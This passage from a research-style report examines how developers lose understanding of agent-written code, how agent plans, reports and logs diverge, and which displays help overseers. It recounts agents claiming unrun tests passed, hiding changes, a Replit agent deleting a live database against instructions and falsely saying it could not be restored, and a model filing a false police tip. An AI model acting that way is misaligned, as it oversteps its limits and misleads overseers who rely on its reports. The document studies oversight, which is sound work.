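This result may exaggerate how much knowledge of their code the agent users had lost. Most chatbot users had typed the correct snippet themselves and could look for their own style, because a model had written the alternative. Agent users had to choose between two snippets written by models. Balepur and colleagues checked that outsiders couldn't guess the right answers, but outsiders don't know a student's style. An overseer also rarely needs to know which of two equivalent snippets the agent wrote.

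The gap in knowing what code is for matters more, because a developer who can't say what a function does will struggle to judge an agent's change to it. One question showed the function that redraws the board and asked what it was for, which tests comprehension in Endsley's sense.

Agent users did no worse on questions about changes, such as what would happen if someone renamed the page element that displays whose turn it is. (The display would stop updating.) Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. The questions also showed the relevant extract, which may have helped, because someone who knows web programming could work out the answer from that. The result is therefore weak evidence that agent users can foresee problems as well as anyone. The double refund in the payment service,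 for example, depends on how the new database handles two simultaneous requests, which no short extract would show.

Part of the overall gap may come from program length. The agent users' main scripts averaged 125 lines and the chatbot users' averaged 83, partly because the chatbot users completed less of the task. Shorter programs are easier to remember. The overall gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how complete each game was, but equally complete games can still differ in length.

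### Changing the code without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot. The experiment found no clear difference in how many of the requirements the two groups met. The former agent users scored 0.038 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.24.

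Balepur and colleagues estimated how two opposing effects contributed to this:

total difference = effect of better starting code + effect of weaker comprehension + everything else

0.038 = 0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065

The agent had left its users with more complete games, which improved their performance on the second task by about 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding of the code lowered it by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the total, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the students' comprehension. Students who understood more may have done better for other reasons, although the researchers adjusted for their scores on an earlier web programming quiz.

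The first task also suggests that the quality of finished work is a poor guide to what its developer knows. Students who had done well on the earlier quiz built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, strong and weak students submitted games of similar quality, but the strong ones still understood theirs better. So a manager who sees only a working feature can't tell whether the person who delivered it could repair it.

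### Does approving each edit help?

The agent users had diffs and summaries to consult and still scored lower. How they handled the edits was related to how well they did:

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 0.78 |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 0.66 |
| Rejected changes or edited them by hand | 15 | 0.66 |
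| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 0.62 |

The groups overlap, because a student could do several of these things in one session. Students also chose how to review, and those who reviewed file by file had scored higher on the earlier quiz (0.71) than those who let changes through automatically (0.60). The link remained after adjusting for quiz scores, but with so few students it is only a reason for further research. Even the file-by-file reviewers fell short of the chatbot users' average of 0.84.

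Prompts showed a similar pattern. Nearly all agent users pasted in the task's requirements at some point, and those who did averaged 0.65. The nine who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms averaged 0.74. This fits the older finding that people understand less when they shift from active to passive processing. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all", and others felt no need to review the code because they could see the website working.

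### Finding bugs in code from a chat assistant

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether weaker understanding makes people miss errors, which Balepur and colleagues did not. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, and they used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third. The tasks included removing a line break from the end of a text and calculating an invoice.

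The experimenter then planted four small errors in each participant's own two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. Participants hadn't known they would have to search for errors.

| | Wrote it alone | Used the chat assistant | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
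| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per error found | 37 s | 60 s | 109 s |

After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people needed 22% less time per error in code they had written alone than in code from the assistant, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The difference between the assistant's code and unseen code was much larger, at 52%, so people had learned quite a lot about the assistant's code by working with it.

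The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds of searching, for a net saving of about nine and a half minutes. With four errors in each method, it also led people to miss about one extra error for every three methods (4 × 0.085 = 0.34 per method). On these figures, using the assistant would be worthwhile if each missed error did less harm than losing about 28 minutes (9.5 ÷ 0.34). Real methods seldom contain four errors, so that threshold would normally be higher, but a duplicate refund could easily do more harm than that.

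The experiment applies to agents only indirectly. Participants who used the assistant wrote prompts, read the replies and put the code in place themselves, whereas an agent does most of that work. The errors also appeared after the code had worked. Participants said that remembering the original helped them find 59% of the errors they caught in their own code and 34% of those they caught in the assistant's code. When an agent makes a mistake during a run, the overseer has never seen a correct version to remember.

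The unseen code is probably the closest match to a long agent run. Participants had read what it was supposed to do but had not helped write it, and for two of the three tasks a model had written the solution. The payment developer at five o'clock is in much the same position, but with 61 changed files instead of one method. The participants missed a third of the errors even though they knew the code contained some.

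A newer model could change the result in either direction. Oertel and colleagues point out that people make fewer corrections to better code and so have less contact with it, but the code may also be closer to what they expect and therefore easier to understand.

### Learning, and two studies without a clear deficit

Some developers hand over work because they don't know how to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people then learn. They had 52 developers use a Python library that was new to them, and randomly assigned them to work with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The developers had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

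The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without the assistant had typically run into three errors while coding, and those with it only one, so the first group had more practice debugging. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because agents require even less participation from the developer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their quiz also tested knowledge of the library in general, and someone can know a library well without knowing what an agent did with it.

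Scores varied widely among the assistant's users. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two others who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. By contrast, the six students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who asked the agent for explanations averaged only 0.64. These groups are too small to show whether asking for explanations helps, and people who ask may differ from those who don't.

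Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, found no clear overall loss of understanding. They asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files, a task much closer to real maintenance than work on a tic-tac-toe game. The students had up to two hours, and 11 of them could use ChatGPT. Afterwards, they all answered questions about the system and sketched how its parts fitted together. Their scores averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it.

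With so few students, this is weak evidence that the two groups understood the code equally well. Based on the spread of the scores, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from an advantage of about 0.2 for the ChatGPT users to a deficit of about 0.25. That range includes the overall deficit of about 0.17 in the experiment with the agent.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages obscure a difference between groups of students. They classed eight students as "AI-steered" because they depended on AI to understand the system or plan the change, and this group averaged 0.36. But the classification was based partly on the students' sketches and answers, so the low score partly reflects how the group was defined. Three of the eight did the experiment without ChatGPT, so using it there can't explain their scores.

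Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, tested 15 graduate students on an unfamiliar program of 3,818 lines. The students worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, but their understanding of the program did not change significantly. They all worked on the same program without Copilot first and then with it, so what they had already learned about the program could have hidden a loss of understanding. After writing code, the students who understood the program best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those who understood it least.

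Most of the questions in these two studies were about software that already existed, while Balepur and colleagues asked about code the students had just produced. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can study the surrounding system while an AI writes the new part.

### Do people know how little they understand?

People who use AI to write code seem to have some idea of what they don't understand, although research on operators gives little reason to trust people's ratings of their own awareness. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and they did understand less. Across both groups, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Part of that reflects the difference between the groups, so it doesn't show how well agent users could judge their understanding relative to one another.

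Oertel and colleagues found a weaker match. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 12 thought they understood their self-written method better, 3 thought they understood the assistant's better, and 18 gave both the same score. Many gave both the highest score, which left no room to express a difference. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time to find each error. Ten people admitted in interviews that they had checked the assistant's code only superficially.

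In the trial with the Python library, people who used the assistant reported learning less, and some said they had been "lazy". The AI-steered students in Alakmeh and colleagues' study rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5.

People may notice more easily that they don't understand a program than that they missed an event. A student can try to recall how their game works and find that they can't, but nothing prompts the payment developer to think about the live database. People who know about a gap in their knowledge don't necessarily close it. The students generally preferred the agent even though they understood their code less, and one rarely reviewed its edits despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

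### Cognitive debt

Developers often call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt". The name adapts "technical debt", which comes from Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of shipping immature code to borrowing money, since the team gains time at first but has extra work later. Oertel and colleagues trace "cognitive debt" to a 2025 study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, where it meant reduced mental engagement.

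The term now has several meanings. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand.

The last definition of cognitive debt is the most useful for an overseer because it doesn't treat every forgotten detail as a problem. For example, a developer's poor understanding of the refund code becomes a problem when a customer complains about a refund. Like code comprehension, cognitive debt concerns only the software, not what happened during the run.

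Calling the gap a debt also suggests that it grows if nobody closes it. That could happen if each change an overseer doesn't understand makes the next one harder to follow. The experiments described here can't show how the gap develops over time because each lasted a single session, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on this.

### What nobody has measured

Professional developers took part in the bug-finding experiment and the trial with the Python library, but they used chat assistants. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study used an agent, but on a very small program. A professional who knows a system well might lose less understanding, because they can fit the agent's changes into what they already know. They might also check less because the system is familiar.

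In a large codebase, a change can also have effects far from the files the agent edited. Even the 250-file online shop is small by commercial standards. A quiz about a few functions would not test whether the payment developer remembered the finance team's nightly job.

The agent runs were also short. Students sent about six prompts in at most 50 minutes, so they were never away from the work for long. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of developers failed to notice harmful changes that an agent made during a task lasting about five hours. But no published experiment has compared what people know after an agent works alone for several hours with what they would know after doing the work themselves.

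It is also unclear what would reduce this loss of knowledge at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Researchers have tested people within minutes of finishing a task, but a developer may not need to explain the refund code until a complaint arrives weeks later.

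## How far can an overseer rely on the agent's report and the logs?

When a customer complains about a double refund, the payment developer will probably open the agent's final report first, because it is short and written for a person to read. A developer who skipped the trace knows about the three-hour run almost entirely from that report and the initial plan. The agent wrote both, but it doesn't choose the wording of the tool-call log, because the program that runs the agent saves each command and its output as they occur.

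### How plans and reports depart from the work

A plan doesn't include what the agent decides later, and it may list steps that the agent drops because they prove difficult or unnecessary. Dropping a step is often sensible, but it matters a great deal if the step was a check the developer was counting on, such as trying the copying script on invented data first. Developers who treat an approved plan as a record of what happened won't notice that the step was skipped.

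A final report can mislead even when all its numbers are right. The payment agent counted the tests correctly, but it called the disabled test unreliable and didn't mention the live database. An agent can also report a result it never established, such as saying the tests pass when it has only read them and not run them.

Compaction can also cause the agent's report to omit events. Suppose the payment agent's session grows too long at minute 120, and the agent replaces the older messages with a summary of the changed files, the failing test and the next steps. It leaves out the database connection because that work seems finished. An hour later, the agent writes the final report from what remains, so it can't mention the connection even if it is honest. The saved trace may still contain the command, since compaction changes what the model reads but not necessarily what the program has stored.

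Facts can also get lost between agents. Mitchell and colleagues point to failures in which one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. If a managing agent writes the final report, it may never have received the fact the overseer most needed.

### Comparing plans, logs and reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these gaps. It uses 5,851 open-source sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, with 355,942 tool calls in total. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median run took about 20 seconds, so the results describe everyday use better than they describe a three-hour run.

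The researchers compared the agent's stated plans, its tool-call log, and its last message in the session, which they treated as the report. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divided the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The researchers then used simple rules to sort steps, claims and tool calls into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and everything else. Not every session had all three records, so the number of sessions varies.

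| Measure | Sessions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence: share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order | 2,646 | 36% |
| Abandonment: share of planned steps that the agent never carried out | 2,646 | 28% |
| Omission: share of the agent's actions that no claim in the report refers to | 5,115 | 91% |
| Recoverability: how well a model could rebuild the log from the report alone, from 0 to 1 | 5,289 | 0.20 |

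The six types are too broad to capture some divergences. Suppose the payment agent had planned to read the old code, write a copying script, run it on invented data and run the tests. The study would classify those steps as read, write, execute, execute. The agent actually ran the script on real customer records, but that also counts as "execute", so the measured divergence would be zero. Other errors push the figures up. The researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that 33 weren't stated in the agent's text, so some steps counted as "abandoned" were never planned.

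Abandoning a plan also didn't indicate bad work. Developers were just as likely to modify the agent's code later when the agent had abandoned its plan as when it had kept to it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35).

The omission figure means that a report referred to about one action in eleven. It sounds alarming, but most of it follows from the length of the reports. The median report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even if all four claims matched, omission in a session with 59 actions would be

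1 − 4 ÷ 59 = 0.93

which is close to the median of 0.95. A claim such as "I updated every file that uses the old database" could cover forty edits and still count as one. Sessions also often include several runs, each with its own closing message, but the study compared only the last message with the log of the whole session. The developer may have read about some of the missing actions earlier.

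Recoverability has the same limitation. It is an F1 score, calculated as twice the number of correctly listed actions divided by the sum of the number listed and the number taken. A model that took 59 actions and listed only four, all correctly, would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13. An average of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean the reports were inaccurate.

The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code than in other sessions. So an overseer can't take a fuller report as a sign that the work needs less checking.

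Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They called their measure "repair":

repair = share of the report's claims that match the plan − share that match the log

Both shares count only matches in the right order. Repair was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, and its median was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair tended to rise with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reports tracked the log when agents followed their plans, but resembled the plan more than the work when agents departed furthest from it.

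If this holds up, an overseer who reads only the plan and the report will find that they agree most where both are least informative. But part of the correlation may come from how divergence and repair are measured. Both rise when the log lacks a type of action that the plan and the report both mention, whatever the reason for the gap. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, report and log, which left the result almost unchanged, but the adjustment doesn't remove this overlap between the measures.

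### Claims without an action behind them

About a third of the claims in the reports concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. A log often can't confirm these directly, so the overseer has to look for the action that would have established them. The hand-checked examples include several where it was missing:

| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
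| All tests pass | Searches through the test files, but no test run | No |
| Changes pushed to the shared copy of the project | Edits and a status check, but no push | No |
| Pull request created | Commands that inspected an automated check, but none that created a pull request | No |
| Merge committed | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge the claims that simple rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of those claims by hand. They found support in the log for 36, but the model had accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 they rejected. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The 63 out of 99 is also not the rate of false claims in ordinary reports, because the sample left out the claims that were easiest to match.

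The failed check suggests that a second agent may not reliably tell an overseer whether the first one's report is true. The model in the study could compare each claim with the session's actions and still gave the agent too much credit. It was a small model from 2025, and a newer one might do better, but someone would have to test that against human judgements.

### Do agents hide their failures?

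Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that an agent that makes an unsupported claim may well have believed it had reached the state it described. They also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, which identified the way agents report progress as one of seven recurring sources of trouble. Most episodes took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust but did no damage, and most of the problems that were visibly resolved required the user to correct the agent explicitly.

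Agents sometimes conceal what they have done. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies that included agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In one test, a model secretly altered a training run, let it look successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. An overseer can't tell from such cases how common concealment is.

Monitoring of larger numbers of responses suggests that blatant dishonesty is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises the system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two completions per million. If a run takes 100 completions, such behaviour would appear in at most about one run in 5,000. Newer models have since replaced Claude Mythos Preview.

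The rate of wrong reports could be much higher than this. The monitoring counted only behaviour it classified as clearly dishonest, and most of a run's completions are routine steps with nothing to misreport. An agent that mistakenly reported running the tests wouldn't be counted, though the mistake would do as much harm as a lie to a developer about to release the payment service.

### The deleted Replit database

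In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit and posting about the project daily on X. More than a week in, the agent deleted the live database despite an instruction to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked". It also said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried the platform's restore function and it worked. According to Lemkin, the agent had earlier covered up faults with invented data and misreported the results of its tests.

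Lemkin could confirm the agent's report of the deletion by looking at the database. The agent also said the data could not be restored, and an attempt to restore it showed that this was false. But no record could confirm the agent's claim that it had panicked. The agent gave that explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusation, and it is no better as evidence than the payment agent's comment that a test was "flaky". Many retellings still gave panic as the cause.

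Lemkin had access to everything that mattered. He could read the session, inspect the database, and restore copies of the project that Replit kept. But a false report from the agent could have stopped him from trying to restore a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The copies were useful because they didn't depend on the agent's account, which would be true with any model, including today's much better ones.

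### A tip that nobody read

A second case shows how long an accurate record can go unread. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Late on 18 July, the model reached a page about a killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

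Two records of Claude's false tip to the police existed from the night it was submitted. Anthropic had the transcript of the test, and the police had the submission in their tip records and an email about it in a spam folder. Police staff could have read the tip, but it had no name or contact details, and they couldn't have known that a model wrote it. Only Anthropic could have connected the tip to the test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until the company told them, and then found it in their own records.

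Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and ending with lower-risk tests like this one. Anthropic stopped the test the day it found the tip but didn't tell the police until 7 October, or 8 October by its own account. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

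The tip never reached investigators, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the disclosed cases to be minimal. It thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The transcript contained the event from the start, but 72 days passed before anyone looked at it.

The number of transcripts makes the logs hard to check. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts that also involved internet access. It came across them in August, while collecting material for METR,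 an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, so some filtering of this kind is unavoidable. But the overseers then rely on another model's reading of the logs, which can go wrong in the same ways as an agent's report.

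### A merge that looked clean

The same problem occurs on a much smaller scale in everyday work. *Notes on Agentic Engineering* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to bring an old branch, a separate line of work on the same code, up to date with the main version. Since the two split, the branch had gained 14 commits and the main version 356. Both had changed some of the same files, which caused five conflicts. The developer had asked for "the simplest option", and the agent resolved every conflict in favour of the branch.

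The merge discarded about nine features by five coworkers. The version-control program reported no problems, and the diff looked plausible because it contained all the edits the developer wanted. The agent was about to ask for permission to publish the result when the developer mentioned that the agent could remove the developer's own code but not other people's. The agent then checked who had written each deleted passage and found the coworkers' work. Redoing the merge properly took about 20 minutes.

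Nobody had made a false statement. The version history contained the names, but the diff didn't display them, and neither the agent nor the developer had thought to look for them. Knowing that several people worked on those files was enough for the developer to ask a useful question, even without knowing which lines were missing.

### Which record to trust for what

An overseer can sort the available records by who or what writes them:

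| Record | Written by | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agent | What the agent intended when it wrote the plan | What it did |
| Final report | Agent | What the agent presents as done, and where to start looking | What it left out, or whether it checked its claims |
| Explanations in the trace | Agent | What reason the agent gave at the time | The real cause of an event |
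| Tool calls and outputs in the trace | The program running the agent | Which commands ran, in what order, and what came back | Whether the result was right or the action was allowed |
| Test results | The test program | Which tests passed on that version of the code | Whether the tests were adequate, or the agent had altered them |
| Diff and version history | The version-control program | Which lines changed and under whose name | Why they changed, or anything outside the files |
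| Records of other systems, such as a database's access log | Those systems | What reached the outside world | Which instruction led to it |

The records a system keeps can also contain text the agent wrote. A commit message in the version history, for example, is the agent's own description of its change. If an agent writes a script that prints "all checks passed", the trace will record those words accurately, but they are only as reliable as the script. In the payment run, the test program correctly counted 411 passes, but the agent had chosen which tests to include.

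System-written records also lose their value if the agent can change them. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting the shared version history. Most were probably legitimate, but the same commands can erase evidence. A log is therefore safest where the agent has no permission to write.

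How much of the log an overseer needs depends on the claim. If the agent reports that it edited a file, one entry in the trace is enough to confirm it. If it reports that the tests pass, the overseer needs to find the test run and check that no relevant edit came after it. A claim that the agent did *not* touch the live database is the hardest to check, because the overseer needs a complete log. The database's own access log is a better source for this than the trace, because it would also include connections made by a script whose actions the trace doesn't record.

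None of this helps with events that nobody asks about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review screens should mark any claim about an outcome that no action in the log verifies. The screen would then mark "all tests pass" when no tests had run, but it would mark nothing in the payment agent's case, because that agent made no claim about the live database.

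## Which displays help an overseer find out what happened?

The payment developer had no reason to ask about the live database, so a useful display would have to show that event without a query. Military researchers worked on much the same problem twenty years ago, for operators who missed changes on a busy radar screen while looking away. Tests of displays for AI agents are more recent and have used runs that lasted minutes, not hours.

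### A table of what changed

A radar screen shows only where aircraft are now, which leaves its operators prone to change blindness. Smallman and St. John describe a remedy called Change History Explicit (CHEX) in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. CHEX detects changes and adds them to a table beside the map. Each row gives the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change. Clicking a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes.

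In the first experiment, undergraduates watched a simulated airspace around a warship and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those with an ordinary display correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task. In a crowded airspace with 40 aircraft, CHEX improved identification speed by 80%.

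The table helped more when it was linked to the map. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not make the unlinked table more helpful.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared CHEX with four other displays, using 35 people and three 15-minute scenarios. The screen showed about 50 aircraft at any time. It went blank without warning five times in each scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

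| Display | What it added to the map | Significant changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | Nothing | 60% |
| Instant replay | A replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Nearly 80% |
| Map with markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | About as many as with CHEX, but with the most wrong reports |
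| CHEX | The linked table | 100% |

CHEX users responded 57% faster than people with the ordinary map. The permanent triangles produced many wrong reports because people could see that an aircraft had changed but had to guess what the change was. Code editors that put a coloured letter beside each changed file have the same limitation. The payment developer could see 61 such letters without knowing which file held the disabled test.

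The perfect score required little more than reading the table and clicking, because the participants' only job was to report significant changes and the table listed exactly those changes. The experiment shows that people can use a correct list quickly, but not that they understand what the changes mean. It also doesn't show how to produce a correct list when events are less predictable than aircraft crossing a line.

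### Why replay disappoints

St. John and colleagues found that people with a basic instant replay took 32 seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 10 for CHEX users. Replay users also reported only half of these changes. Watching the replay took time, even though a two-minute gap lasts only six seconds at 20 times normal speed, and people still had to spot each change among some 50 moving aircraft.

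They kept using it anyway, more than 30 times per scenario, and no less often in the last scenario than in the first. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence that a feature helps people, including when a vendor reports that overseers love its session replays. A replay of the payment run at the same speed would last nine minutes and show a tool call every 1.6 seconds.

Looking at the past can still help if people don't have to search for the right moment. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, report on a tool with two kinds of replay. One played back a stretch of time at high speed. The other let users click an event in a timeline to see the map as it was at that moment. Selecting events helped more, particularly when people had missed complex changes. For an agent run, the equivalent is a link from an event to the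 command and its output.

### Timelines for supervisors

An overseer does more than report changes, and *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) describes a test closer to the job. Each of 24 participants, half of them with military training, acted as a mission commander in charge of a simulated team of drone operators protecting a convoy. They could stop the convoy, change its route, reassign drones or ask for outside intelligence.

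The timeline covered the past ten minutes and the next five. It had a row for each of four kinds of event: attacks on the convoy, lost drones, changes in the communication links, and "late strikes", in which the convoy would come within range of an enemy before friendly forces were due to destroy that enemy. Clicking on most events showed more detail on the map.

Each participant completed one 20-to-25-minute scenario with the timeline and one without it. Twice per scenario, they had to leave for two minutes to solve a geography puzzle. They took an average of 9.8 seconds to resume the mission with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it. The quality of their decisions also differed significantly. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) reports that a timeline of this kind made recovery faster and more accurate, but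 the paper may well describe the same experiment.

Better decisions would matter far more to a developer than the 18 seconds saved. But the timeline's designers knew in advance which four kinds of event a commander needed, and the simulation could calculate from the convoy's speed and the strike schedule that a strike would be late, so commanders didn't have to work that out themselves. No program can as easily predict that a new database will let two refunds through.

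### When the table gets in the way

Change tables can also do harm. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) tested CHEX, a change table, with people who were busy with other tasks. The 51 students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive, shoot them down and notice when a harmless one turned hostile, and about half of the students had CHEX.

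The students with the CHEX table missed 14.9% of the critical changes and the others missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But more enemy aircraft hit the ship when students had the table, and they rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3. They looked at the table only 2.4% of the time. They were also more likely to look straight at a change and fail to register it.

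Vallières and colleagues then removed all the tasks except noticing changes and tested 39 other students. This time CHEX users missed far fewer changes, responded faster and reported a lower mental load than students without it.

The poor result in the first experiment may be partly because this version of CHEX listed every change. Each four-minute scenario had 33 changes, only eight of them critical, and the table didn't distinguish those eight from the rest. But clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the same table helped students who had nothing else to do.

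A developer who sits down at the end of the day to find out what happened is more like the second group, while someone answering questions from four agents at once is more like the first and might do worse with another permanent panel. It seems sensible to show the list of changes only when the overseer turns to a particular run.

### Checking the work of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of displays for AI agents. The tests used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent works in a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The sessions lasted an hour and covered several tasks, so the agent's runs were short.

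Magentic-UI displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. In the first study, participants used this display while running three tasks at once. The outcome was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

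The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct saving. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Participants liked the summaries and screenshots when they returned to a run, but many found the material long and repetitive. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back".

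### Process or outcome?

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took finished runs and prepared by hand three shorter views of them. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification view was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't want guest passes. The full trace was still available with all three views.

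Participants had to say whether each answer was right or that they didn't have enough information to decide. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

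Each view had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations give more reason to distrust the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can include one that was done badly, and a flowchart doesn't show that. A flowchart of the payment run, for example, would show a reasonable process of writing the script, trying it on data, running the tests and fixing what failed.

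Some people using the specification view felt lost without the story of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study combined the checklist with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the important part. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

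| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
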